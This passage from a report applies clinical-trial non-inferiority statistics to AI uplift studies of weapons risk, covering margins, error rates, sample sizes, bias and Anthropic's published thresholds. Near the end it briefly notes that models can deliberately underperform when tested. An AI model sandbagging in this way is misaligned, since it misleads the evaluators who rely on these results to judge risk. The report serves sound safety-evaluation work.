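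FDA asked its advisers that month about both limits, and about whether safety findings for some drugs in a class should apply to the rest. In March 2020, FDA (2020) announced a draft that replaced the 2008 guidance. FDA based the new recommendations on the advisers' discussion of the outcome trials, and no longer required companies to rule out particular levels of cardiovascular risk. Pink Sheet reports that the recommendations instead emphasised longer exposure to the drug and a broader range of safety checks.

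FDA relaxed the rule after a series of large trials had given reassuring results. Before 2008, these drugs had little cardiovascular data at the time of approval, so the absence of a visible problem was weak evidence of safety. AI developers have no comparable series of uplift studies, and older results would be a weaker guide because new models are usually more capable than those already studied. The two-stage rule also relied on FDA's ability to act if the later trial went badly, whereas a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after publishing them.

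### How small steps add up

A drug can pass a non-inferiority trial and still be worse than the drug it was tested against. If the new drug then becomes the standard for testing the next one, the losses accumulate. Suppose mortality is 0.5 percentage points higher with each successor to streptokinase than with the drug before it. Each could meet the 1.05-point margin in a large enough trial, but after four successors, 2.0 points of streptokinase's 2.1-point benefit would be gone.

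Chains of AI models can drift in the same way. In the earlier example, four releases, each within a five-point margin, raised the success rate from 10% to 26%. On the ratio scale the increases multiply, so five releases that each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.25 raise it about threefold in total. One solution is to limit the total increase and divide that limit between releases. A developer that would accept at most a doubling over four releases could allow each one a factor of about 1.19.

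Anthropic acknowledged in the May 2025 system card (the test report released with a model) for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models that comparing new models with older ones can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. On a set of biology questions, the new models scored 0.45 and 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because of this effect, Anthropic treated the similar scores as only weak evidence against a strong increase in capability.

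Comparing every model with the same fixed reference prevents drift. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

### Margins chosen after the results

Campbell and Gustafson simulated equivalence tests with margins chosen after the results were known. The tests wrongly declared equivalence at most 5% of the time when the margin was independent of the data, but this error rate rose as the margin followed the data more closely.

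This result is also the best argument for accepting a margin set late, because a margin can be independent of the data even if it was not in the study plan. The insulin margin was an existing standard. For daclatasvir, a hepatitis C drug, FDA calculated a margin from other trials after the company had run a study without one. Both decisions are defensible because the figures came from outside the study, although a regulator might still choose among several outside sources after seeing which would give a margin the drug could meet. Tightening a margin afterwards is less suspicious than widening it. The researchers in a trial of two anaesthetics conceded that their margin might look too generous, but noted that a margin of 1.5% would have led to the same conclusion.

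A margin chosen early can still be too generous. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a pill meant to replace warfarin for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The company had set a margin of two percentage points for the rate of strokes and similar events, and the drug passed in both trials. If 2% of patients on warfarin have such an event, that margin allows the new drug to double the rate. FDA's advisers later decided that the margin was too generous, and FDA refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage.

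AI developers could avoid most of this by publishing the margin and the reasoning behind it before recruiting participants. An outside body could do more by setting the margin itself, since it would have less reason to choose one that suits a particular AI model.

### Ratios and differences when success is rare

The choice of scale matters most when the baseline rate is close to zero, as it probably is for the most dangerous tasks. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without a model. A margin of five percentage points would allow 51 in 1,000, which is 51 times the baseline, and the UK trials' median margin of eight points would allow 81 times the baseline. A margin set as a risk ratio of 1.3 would allow only 1.3 in 1,000.

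It is therefore safer to state the margin as a ratio, but a ratio is very hard to test directly. At this baseline, a study would need about 611,000 participants to reach the 611 events the diabetes rule requires.

Researchers can get around this by giving people an easier task, measuring the ratio there and assuming that it also holds for the real one. Drug research offers some support for this assumption, since FDA notes that ratios may be more stable than differences when event rates vary between groups of patients. But an easier task limits how large the measured ratio can be. If 20% of people succeed without the model, the ratio cannot exceed 5 even if everyone with the model succeeds, whereas a model could in principle make success 100 times more likely on a task that one in 1,000 people can do without it.

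### From tolerable harm to a tolerable ratio

A margin for the ratio can be derived from four quantities:

- N, the number of attempts a year
- p, the share that succeed without the model
- H, the number of deaths per success
- A, the additional expected deaths a year that would be acceptable

Existing expected deaths are N × p × H. A model that multiplies the success rate by R adds N × p × H × (R − 1), so the largest tolerable ratio is:

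R = 1 + A / (N × p × H)

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people. That is an average of one success every 50 years, or 200 expected deaths a year. If 50 more expected deaths a year would be acceptable, the largest tolerable ratio is 1.25, or one success every 40 years. All these figures are invented, and the table shows how the answer changes with each assumption.

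| Assumptions | Expected deaths a year without the model | Largest tolerable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 1.25 |
| One attempt in 10,000 succeeds | 20 | 3.5 |
| 200 attempts a year | 2,000 | 1.025 |
| Each success kills 100 people | 2 | 26 |
| The model also leads to 10% more attempts | 200 | 1.14 |

A large ratio is more tolerable when the baseline success rate is low, when there are few attempts, or when each success causes few deaths, because multiplying a very small risk may still leave a small one. Experts could easily disagree about any of these inputs by a factor of 10, so the calculation should usually give a range of margins, and a cautious developer would use the low end.

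The last row shows a risk that no uplift study can measure. If a model encourages more people to try, total harm rises even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The calculation also treats one disaster that kills 10,000 people as no worse than 10,000 separate deaths, and anyone who considers the disaster worse would want a smaller margin.

### The thresholds that developers have published

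Few developers have published anything resembling a margin for uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic.

Anthropic ran its trials to decide whether a model needed a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the relevant threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons of mass destruction. Setting a margin requires putting a number on "significantly". In its cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, Anthropic counted an uplift of fivefold or more as significant additional risk and an uplift of 2.8-fold or less as acceptable. Results between the two fall in a middle zone, similar to ratios between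 1.3 and 1.8 under the diabetes rule.

Anthropic attributes both figures to an analysis of possible threats but has not published the derivation. It names the number of potential attackers as one of its uncertainties. It withholds details of the threats to avoid encouraging misuse, which is a reasonable ground for keeping attack methods secret but leaves outsiders unable to check the margin. Anthropic said it shared its complete assessment with outside evaluators. If the 2.8-fold figure applied to real success rates, it would mean accepting added harm equal to 1.8 times the existing expected harm. In the first row of the table above, that would be 360 more deaths a year.

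In practice, Anthropic applied the thresholds to a different kind of "uplift", the ratio of average scores between participants who wrote a plan with Claude and those who wrote one without it. Experts at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

| Model | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 |
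| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

A plan that scores 2.5 times as many points is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. Every participant in the Claude 4 trial made at least one critical error, so if success had required a plan with no critical errors, both groups would have scored zero and the ratio between them would have been undefined. Anthropic says that written plans are much weaker evidence than real attempts, but that it used a similar threshold to be conservative.

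The comparison group's score also limits the ratio, because no score can exceed 100%. In the Claude 4 trial that group scored 25%, so even perfect scores with a model would have given a ratio of only 4, below the fivefold threshold. Anthropic gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant a difference between the groups, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it meant an average score of 80%, a threshold Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model could have reached it.

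Changes to the grading also change the ratio. When Deloitte updated its list, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, while the 2.8-fold threshold stayed the same. A margin on a test score is meaningful only for a fixed version of the test.

The timing of the thresholds was better for the later models. Anthropic says it registered the 80% score in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it attributes the fold figures to "further threat analysis" without saying whether that analysis came before the results. The fold figures were already public when Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models. It compared the estimated ratios with those figures, whereas a non-inferiority test would have used the upper end of a confidence interval. Claude Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections and released the model with them.

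For a separate trial with PhD-level experts, Anthropic registered a lower threshold. It would treat an average score more than twice the comparison group's, or critical errors on fewer than a quarter of the possible points, as an important sign of rising capability. Claude Opus 4.5 came very close to the first, at 1.97 times the comparison group's average, but not to the second, with an average of 5.8 critical errors against a limit of 4.5. Anthropic described both thresholds as highly conservative and said it might revise them.

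The same results show how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 1.82 in an earlier expert trial, so the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 8% higher. But participants in the later trial had four days instead of two, which also helped the comparison group. The ratios imply that the comparison groups scored about 27% in the earlier trial and 34% in the later one, so the model's advantage grew from about 22 percentage points to 33, an increase of nearly half.

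Anthropic's 2026 conclusions about chemical and biological risk use words where the 2025 cards gave fold figures. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons as "limited", with some uncertainty. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model crosses the higher threshold if it lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. These descriptions don't show whether Anthropic still uses the 2.8-fold and fivefold figures in its decisions. A study could test a claim of "limited" uplift only after someone had specified the largest increase that counts as limited.

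## Choosing error rates and sample size

After setting a margin, researchers have to decide how often they are willing to reach the wrong conclusion, and then recruit enough people to keep errors that rare.

### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

A non-inferiority test can pass a model that adds at least as much risk as the margin, or fail a model whose added risk is acceptable. Quality-control engineers face the same problem when they test a sample from a batch of goods. They call the probability of passing a bad batch the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. With AI models, the public bears the consumer's risk, while the developer bears the producer's risk because it may have to delay a release or add safeguards the model did not need.

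Reversing the hypotheses swaps the controls on these errors. In a difference test for harm, the 5% significance level limits false positives, which protects the developer, while the public gets the weaker protection of the study's power, conventionally 80%. In a non-inferiority test, the significance level limits the consumer's risk to 5%, and the power determines the producer's risk. The blog post *Edwards, Lindman, and Savage (1963) on why the p-value is still so dominant* quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who asked in 1997 why researchers insist on 5% or 1% for one error but regularly accept 20% for the other.

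With a 5% consumer's risk, more than 5% of the models that pass can be harmful. Suppose developers test 100 models, of which 90 add exactly as much risk as the margin and 10 add none. With 90% power, an average of nine harmless models and 4.5 of the others pass, so a third of the models that pass are at the margin.

### What each error costs

The 5% level is only a convention, and pesticide assessors use 20% for honeybees. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence alone cannot determine the right level. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. To use his examples, most people would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles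 is not defective.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) applies the argument to animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A strict significance level reduces false alarms but makes the studies more likely to miss a real cancer risk. False alarms lead to too much regulation, which costs industry money, and missed risks lead to too little, which harms public health. Anyone who sets the level deliberately has to weigh these harms against each other. A larger study would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a single two-year study of 200 rats.

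A small calculation shows how the losses from each kind of error can determine the level. Suppose an uplift study is large enough to combine a 5% consumer's risk with a 10% producer's risk, and that one model in 10 is exactly at the margin while the rest add no risk. Holding back a harmless model counts as a loss of 1. The last two columns give the average loss per model tested if wrongly passing a model counts as a loss of 20 or 200.

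| Consumer's risk | Producer's risk | Average cost if a wrong pass costs 20 | Average cost if a wrong pass costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.42 | 4.02 |

Of these four levels, 5% gives the lowest expected loss if a wrong pass carries a loss of 20, and 1% gives the lowest if it carries a loss of 200. The figures are invented, but any developer that uses the 5% level implicitly accepts some such set of losses.

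Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. The harm from a mistake depends on the decision, and one finding may inform several decisions. In Jeffrey's example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be strong enough to justify inoculating monkeys but not children. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, similarly argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by stating their uncertainty carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

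Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a certain probability must accept another hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion, arguing that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons.

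Jeffrey's advice works well for reporting an uplift study. If researchers publish the confidence interval, a government that wants a 1% consumer's risk can apply its own standard to a result that the developer judged at 5%. The advice works less well for planning, because someone has to choose the sample size before there are results, and a small study cannot keep the probability of both errors low, whatever level readers later apply. An interval also does not remove the judgements that went into the data. Douglas describes how pathologists examined the same rat liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Graders in an uplift study face similar borderline cases when they decide whether a participant's work counts as a success.

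### How many people a study needs

The required sample size follows from the non-inferiority test on the risk ratio. Let n be the number of people in each group, R the margin, and T the true risk ratio that the researchers expect. The success rates are p₀ without the model and p₁ = T × p₀ with it. The standard error of the logarithm of the observed ratio is then approximately:

SE = √{[(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀] / n}

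To pass at the 5% level, the observed log ratio has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below log R. It varies around log T, and 90% of the time it is no more than 1.282 standard errors above log T. The study therefore has 90% power if these two points coincide:

log T + 1.282 × SE = log R − 1.645 × SE

Substituting for SE and solving for n gives:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀] / [log(R/T)]²

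For other error rates, researchers can replace 1.645, which sets the consumer's risk, and 1.282, which sets the producer's risk.

In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 6.6% of the comparison group completed the main laboratory tasks. If that is the baseline rate and the model has no effect, each group contributes 0.934/0.066, or 14.15, to the square brackets, for a total of 28.3. Multiplying by 2.927², or 8.56, gives 242. Dividing that by the square of log 2, or 0.48, gives about 505 people per group for a margin of 2.

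| Baseline rate | True ratio | Margin | Highest success rate within the margin | People per group | Expected successes without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 1 | 2 | 13.2% | 505 | 33 |
| 6.6% | 1 | 3 | 19.8% | 201 | 13 |
| 6.6% | 1 | 5 | 33% | 94 | 6 |
| 6.6% | 1.4 | 2 | 13.2% | about 1,610 | 107 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 100% | 36 | 18 |

The required sample size depends on the assumed true ratio as much as on the margin. A model that raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4 is within a margin of 2, but showing this takes more than three times as many people as it would for a model with no effect. With only 505 people per group, such a model would pass about half the time. A developer who expects the model to raise the success rate a little should plan for that increase rather than assume a ratio of 1 to make the study affordable.

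The study needs only 36 people per group because it tests a weak claim, that the model does not double the success rate. When half of people succeed without the model, doubling that rate would mean everyone succeeds, so a pass shows only that the model does not guarantee success. A margin of 1.5, which allows a success rate of up to 75%, would require about 105 people per group.

Researchers also have to guess the baseline rate in advance, and they can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8%. At that rate, a non-inferiority study with a risk ratio margin of 2 needs about 154 people per group for 90% power. If the baseline turns out to be 6.6%, the study's power falls to about 49%. In a non-inferiority test, overestimating the baseline mainly hurts the developer, because a harmless model is less likely to pass.

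### Checking the formula by simulation

The formula, like the test it comes from, is unreliable when few people succeed. Hong and colleagues dropped their planned test for this reason and used Fisher's exact test instead. In the study with 94 people per group and a margin of 5, only about six people in each group would be expected to succeed if the model has no effect, so researchers should check the study's error rates before relying on them.

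To simulate the study, a computer draws a random number of successes for each group, assuming that every participant has a 6.6% chance of success. It applies the planned test, records whether the model passes, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The share of passes estimates the power. The researchers then change the success rate in the AI group to 33%, which puts the model exactly at the margin, and run the simulation again. The share of passes now estimates the consumer's risk.

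This study is small enough to calculate the power and consumer's risk directly, by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes that pass. The power is about 85% instead of 90%, and the consumer's risk is about 5.6% instead of 5%. These differences are modest but can be larger when successes are rarer. The researchers could restore the power by recruiting more people. They could lower the consumer's risk by using an exact or score-based test, which handles small counts better. They should also repeat the simulation with other plausible baseline rates, dropout rates and true ratios.

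### Getting more information from each participant

Few organisations can put 1,000 people through a laboratory task that lasts weeks. Researchers can learn more from each participant in several ways, but each makes the result less relevant or adds assumptions.

Researchers can choose a more common outcome, such as reaching an intermediate milestone, or one with more than two values. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, plans a blood-pressure study to detect a difference of 15 units when readings have a standard deviation of 20. If scores in an uplift study had the same standard deviation and the margin were 15 points, about 31 people per group would be enough for a 5% consumer's risk and 90% power. But researchers would have to justify a margin on the score, which is as hard as it was for Anthropic's graded plans.

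Counting the steps that each person completes is closer to the real outcome. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps and compared how far people got using ordinal regression, a method for ranked outcomes. Their version assumes that access to AI multiplies the odds of getting further by the same factor at every stage of a task, which would be wrong if a model helped people get started but not with the hardest step. If a model makes people 1.1 times as likely to get through each of eight successive steps, it makes them about 2.1 times as likely to complete all eight, so a margin that looks strict for a single step may be far too generous for the whole task.

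If researchers measure participants' ability before the study, they can adjust for some of the variation between people. For a graded score, adjusting for a baseline test that correlates 0.5 with the final score reduces the required sample by about a quarter, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half. In Hong and colleagues' trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success on one task among people without AI, so a reasoning test might be a useful baseline measure. Researchers should choose the baseline measures and the method of adjustment in advance. The reduction in sample size is usually smaller for yes-or-no outcomes. An adjusted odds ratio also generally differs from an unadjusted one, even in a perfectly balanced trial, so the equivalence margin has to apply to whichever odds ratio the researchers report.

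Asking each participant to attempt several tasks also gives more data, but less than the number of attempts suggests, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on others. With a correlation of 0.4 between tasks, five attempts by one person give only about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. A hierarchical model can handle this. It estimates an effect for each task while assuming that the effects come from a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Hong and colleagues used this approach because few participants completed some tasks, but they added the analysis after the trial. A developer who wanted to base a non-inferiority claim on such a model would have to specify it before the trial.

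The statistical model assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. With only five tasks, it is hard to estimate how much the effects vary, so the answer depends partly on the researchers' starting assumptions. The average effect can also be reassuringly small even when the AI model helps greatly with one task. If that task is the one that stops most people in practice, the average is the wrong quantity to bound.

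A sequential design recruits people in batches and allows the study to stop early if the answer is clear. Each extra look at the data gives a bad model another chance to pass. With two equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the consumer's risk rises to about 8%. Testing at about 3% each time brings it back to 5%, but the study needs somewhat more people if it runs to the end. Early stopping also leaves less data on particular groups of users, and it saves little when everyone works on a long task at the same time. If the developer updates the model between batches, the combined result may not describe any single version.

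The researchers can also use the first batch to check the overall success rate without comparing the groups, and recruit more people if that rate is lower than expected. This would help with the kind of planning error Hong and colleagues made, if the budget allows a larger study.

### Power calculated after the study

Some researchers respond to a null finding by calculating the study's power from its own results. They assume that the true effect equals the observed one and ask how often a similar study would find it significant. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles recommending some form of power calculation after the data are in, as a way to interpret null findings, in 19 journals. They showed that the version based on the observed effect, which they call observed power, adds nothing, because the p-value completely determines it. For a one-sided test at the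 5% level that uses the normal distribution, the relationship is:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 50% |

In this test, a non-significant result can never have an observed power above 50%, so it is always false to claim that a study found nothing despite high observed power. Higher observed power also makes a non-significant result less reassuring, because it corresponds to a lower p-value and therefore to stronger evidence that the model has an effect.

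Other researchers calculate the power to detect an effect of a fixed size and treat a null finding as evidence that the true effect is smaller. But the data may still be compatible with an effect of that size, as in the earlier example of a 20-point rise. Hoenig and Heisey describe a null finding from a study with about 97% power to detect an effect of 4. The study's 95% confidence interval extended to 4.01, so it included 4.

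*Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) gives an example of a high-powered trial with a nonsignificant result whose data favour a doubling of risk over no effect. In this imaginary trial, 48 of 1,000 people on a new treatment have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 on a placebo. The p-value for the hypothesis of no effect is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubling of risk is over 85%, so a company might claim that a well-powered trial found no added risk. But the estimated risk ratio is 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 2.33. The p-value for the hypothesis of a doubling is 0.20, and the data are 2.3 times as probable if the treatment doubles the risk as if it has no effect. The treatment also fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2, with a one-sided p-value of 0.10.

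Power calculations are also easy to manipulate, because analysts can choose both the baseline rate and the effect size. Greenland describes a lawsuit, in which he was an expert for the plaintiffs, over whether the drug gabapentin increases suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The company's expert calculated that trials with 4,932 patients had 80% power to detect a 3.18-fold increase. According to Greenland, the expert had taken a baseline rate of 0.22% from trials of many epilepsy drugs, and had picked the 3.18 ratio because it gave 80% power. The rate among patients on a placebo in the gabapentin trials was about 0.05%, and at that rate the power to detect a doubling was below 10%. Only three patients in these trials had an event. The approximate interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.15 to 8.8, so the results were compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in risk.

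Some writers still accept power as a guide to completed studies. The blog Error Statistics (2016), in a response to Greenland, blames such errors on the misuse of power analysis rather than on power analysis itself. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics are wrong to trust power calculations unconditionally when they are made before a study but treat later ones as suspect. Later calculations differ in the effect sizes they use. Hong and colleagues used the baseline rate they had observed but fixed the effect sizes themselves, and reported about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Unlike observed power, these figures add information to the p-value, because they show that the study had little chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They do not show which effects the data rule out. For that, Colegrave and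 Ruxton (2003) recommend confidence intervals, and Greenland recommends reporting the p-value against the specific effect that matters. If that effect is the margin, the one-sided version of this p-value is the result of the non-inferiority test.

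## Running the study so that a null result is informative

A small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but the test does not correct for errors that make the two groups look more alike than they should. If people in the AI group ignore the model, or people in the comparison group secretly use one, the estimated effect moves towards zero and a harmful model is more likely to pass.

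Suppose 10% of people complete a task without a model and 30% complete it with one, a risk ratio of 3. In the study, 40% of the AI group never use the model and 20% of the comparison group use it against the rules. If neither behavior is related to ability, the expected success rates are 22% and 14%, a ratio of 1.57. The model should fail a test with a risk ratio margin of 2, because using it triples the success rate. The table shows how often it would pass that test at the 5% level.

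| People per group | Chance of passing if everyone follows the rules | Chance of passing with non-use and leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 500 | below 0.01% | 53% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 79% |
| 2,000 | below 0.01% | 97% |

Recruiting more people makes a biased study more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. The 5% limit on the consumer's risk holds only if the study measures the effect it claims to measure.

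Random errors in a graded score widen the confidence interval without moving the average difference, so they make the test harder to pass. Errors in a yes-or-no outcome usually move the estimate. If graders in a well-run version of this study wrongly passed 5% of the failures, the rates would rise from 10% and 30% to 14.5% and 33.5%, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.3.

The effect of dropouts depends on who leaves and how researchers count them. In a study where 30% of the AI group and 10% of a 100-person comparison group would succeed if everyone stayed, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If a quarter of each group leaves for reasons unrelated to how they would have done, and the researchers count them as failures, the difference shrinks to 15 points but the ratio stays at 3. If the only dropouts are 40 of the 90 people in the comparison group who would have failed,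 and the researchers exclude them, that group's success rate rises to about 17% and the ratio falls to 1.8.

### Assay sensitivity

Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to reveal a real difference. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of the ICH E10 guideline, defines it for drug trials as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates its assay sensitivity when it finds one drug better than another, but not when it finds two drugs similar, because they would also look similar if neither had worked.

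In place of a direct demonstration, FDA accepts a record of earlier trials of the same design regularly showing that the established drug works, combined with evidence that the new trial was well run. That record is missing for some conditions, including depression and anxiety. Established drugs for these conditions work, but well-run trials often fail to show that they are better than a placebo, partly because many patients on a placebo also improve. A trial that finds a new antidepressant similar to an old one may therefore have been unable to detect a difference.

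Poor conduct can undermine a trial even when its design has worked well before. FDA's examples include patients who do not take the drug, patients who take other medicines that mask its effect, and patients who would have recovered anyway. Assessors who know that everyone is receiving an active drug may also record improvement too readily. An unusually high or low cure rate on the established drug is a warning that the trial differed from earlier ones.

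The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) asks companies to decide in advance how they will assess assay sensitivity. Usually nobody can tell how much bias a fault in the trial has caused, so serious doubts may make the result impossible to interpret.

The most direct remedy is a three-arm trial that randomly assigns patients to the new drug, the established drug or a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect of that size. Where a long period on a placebo would be unethical, the FDA suggests a short placebo period at the start, which can at least establish sensitivity to short-term effects.

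### Positive controls

In a safety study, the group that establishes assay sensitivity has to receive something harmful. FDA says a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does. Toxicologists call this a positive control. When they test whether a chemical damages DNA, for example, they also test a substance known to damage it. If the known substance has no visible effect, the test has failed, and they cannot count the chemical's clean result as evidence of safety.

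A positive control is most useful when its effect is about as large as the smallest effect that matters. For the heart-rhythm studies described earlier, the FDA recommends a control that lengthens the average QT interval by about 5 milliseconds, close to the level that concerns regulators. A control that lengthened it by 50 milliseconds would show only that the study could detect a very large effect.

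In an uplift study, the positive control could be a group coached by a human expert instead of using a model. If the coached participants do much better than those with internet search alone, but participants with the model do not, the task and grading were at least able to show a large benefit. If the coached group does no better either, the study gives little reassurance about the model.

The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the coaching has. At the 6.6% baseline rate in Hong and colleagues' biology trial, about 35 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting coaching that raises the success rate fivefold, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting coaching that doubles the rate would take about 350 per group. A small coached group is therefore feasible, but it is a weak check on a study that claims to rule out a doubling.

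A group coached by a human expert won't reveal problems caused by a model refusing requests or by participants prompting it poorly, because neither happens with a human expert. Researchers could check for these problems by adding a group that uses an older model whose effect on the same task they already know.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that uplift studies test people alone, the model alone and people with the model. None of these conditions is a positive control. Hong and colleagues' trial also lacked one, since it compared a group with AI to a group with only the internet. A coached group might have helped explain why so few people in either group completed the main tasks.

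### Counting everyone or only those who followed the rules

When participants break the rules, researchers must decide whose results to count. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the rules. In an ordinary trial of whether a drug works, intention-to-treat is usually the cautious choice, because people who did not take the drug dilute its apparent benefit.

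In a non-inferiority trial, the same dilution makes a false pass more likely. FDA therefore warns, in its edition of the ICH E9 guideline on trial statistics, that including every participant in the analysis is generally not conservative in these trials. But it does not recommend the per-protocol analysis as the safe alternative, since people who follow the protocol may differ in ability or motivation from those who do not.

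The table gives two invented examples. In both, 40% of the AI group never use the model and everyone in the comparison group follows the rules. In the first, ability is unrelated to who uses the model. In the second, the non-users are the most able participants, who succeed 30% of the time without the model. The others succeed 5% of the time without it and 20% of the time with it.

| | Non-users are typical | Non-users are the most able |
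|---|---|---|
| Success in the comparison group | 10% | 15% |
| Success in the AI group, counting everyone | 22% | 24% |
| Success in the AI group, counting only users | 30% | 20% |
| Rise by intention-to-treat | 12 points | 9 points |
| Rise by per-protocol | 20 points | 5 points |
| True rise among users | 20 points | 15 points |

The per-protocol analysis is right in the first example. In the second, it removes the strongest people from the AI group but not from the comparison group, so it underestimates the effect by two-thirds. The estimated rise would fall within a 10-point margin in both analyses, although the true rise among users is well outside it.

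Published trials do not show that either intention-to-treat or per-protocol analysis is always more conservative. *Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* (Turgeon, Reid and Rainkie, 2018) cites a review of 182 non-inferiority comparisons, 117 of which reported both analyses. The results differed in five, and intention-to-treat was more conservative in four of those. Five cases are too few to support a rule, but they cast doubt on the advice to prefer the per-protocol analysis.

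FDA's edition of ICH E9 recommends planning both analyses and explaining any disagreement. Agreement makes the result more credible, but having to exclude a large share of participants casts doubt on the trial itself. The newer European Medicines Agency draft advises against using per-protocol groups by default. It asks companies to define the effect they want to measure before choosing an analysis that suits it. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials* (Morgan et al., 2025) similarly objects that the usual advice in favour of per-protocol analysis ignores the choice of effect and the risk of bias.

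A study of an AI model can estimate either the effect of having access to the model or the effect of using it. The effect of access may be the right measure for a model that millions of casual users will receive. The effect of use usually matters more for dangerous tasks, because someone determined to cause harm would presumably use the model.

Researchers can estimate the effect of using the model by dividing the intention-to-treat difference by the difference between the groups in the proportion of people who used it. In the two examples, 12 divided by 0.6 gives 20 points, and 9 divided by 0.6 gives 15, both correct. This simple form of instrumental-variable estimation assumes that being offered the model makes no difference to people who do not use it, and the estimate applies only to people whose use depended on their group. The confidence interval widens by about the same factor, so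 poor compliance makes the test harder to pass, as it should. The method requires a record of who used AI in both groups.

A bias towards zero makes the test slightly harder for the developer to pass if the model makes people worse at a task, because dilution then raises the estimate. The European Medicines Agency notes the equivalent for drugs, but expects companies to plan mainly for the case in which the new treatment is worse, because a false pass is most likely in that case.

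### Participants who do not get the model's full help

In an AI study, a participant who has the model but gets little out of it is like a patient who does not take the drug. One cause is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or extra training to draw out what a model can do. Weak elicitation is likely if the model alone completes steps that participants with access to it fail, which is a good reason to include Vaccaro and colleagues' model-alone condition. Specialists can prepare prompts and tools before the study, and the researchers can test whether extra computing time or further training of the model changes the results.

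The model may also refuse to help. The conversation logs will show these refusals, and participants often return to internet search afterwards. If the claim is about the public version of the model, refusals are part of what the study should measure. If it is about what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards, participants need a version that does not refuse. Vaccaro and colleagues add that models can deliberately underperform when tested, so a poor result may not mean the model lacks the ability.

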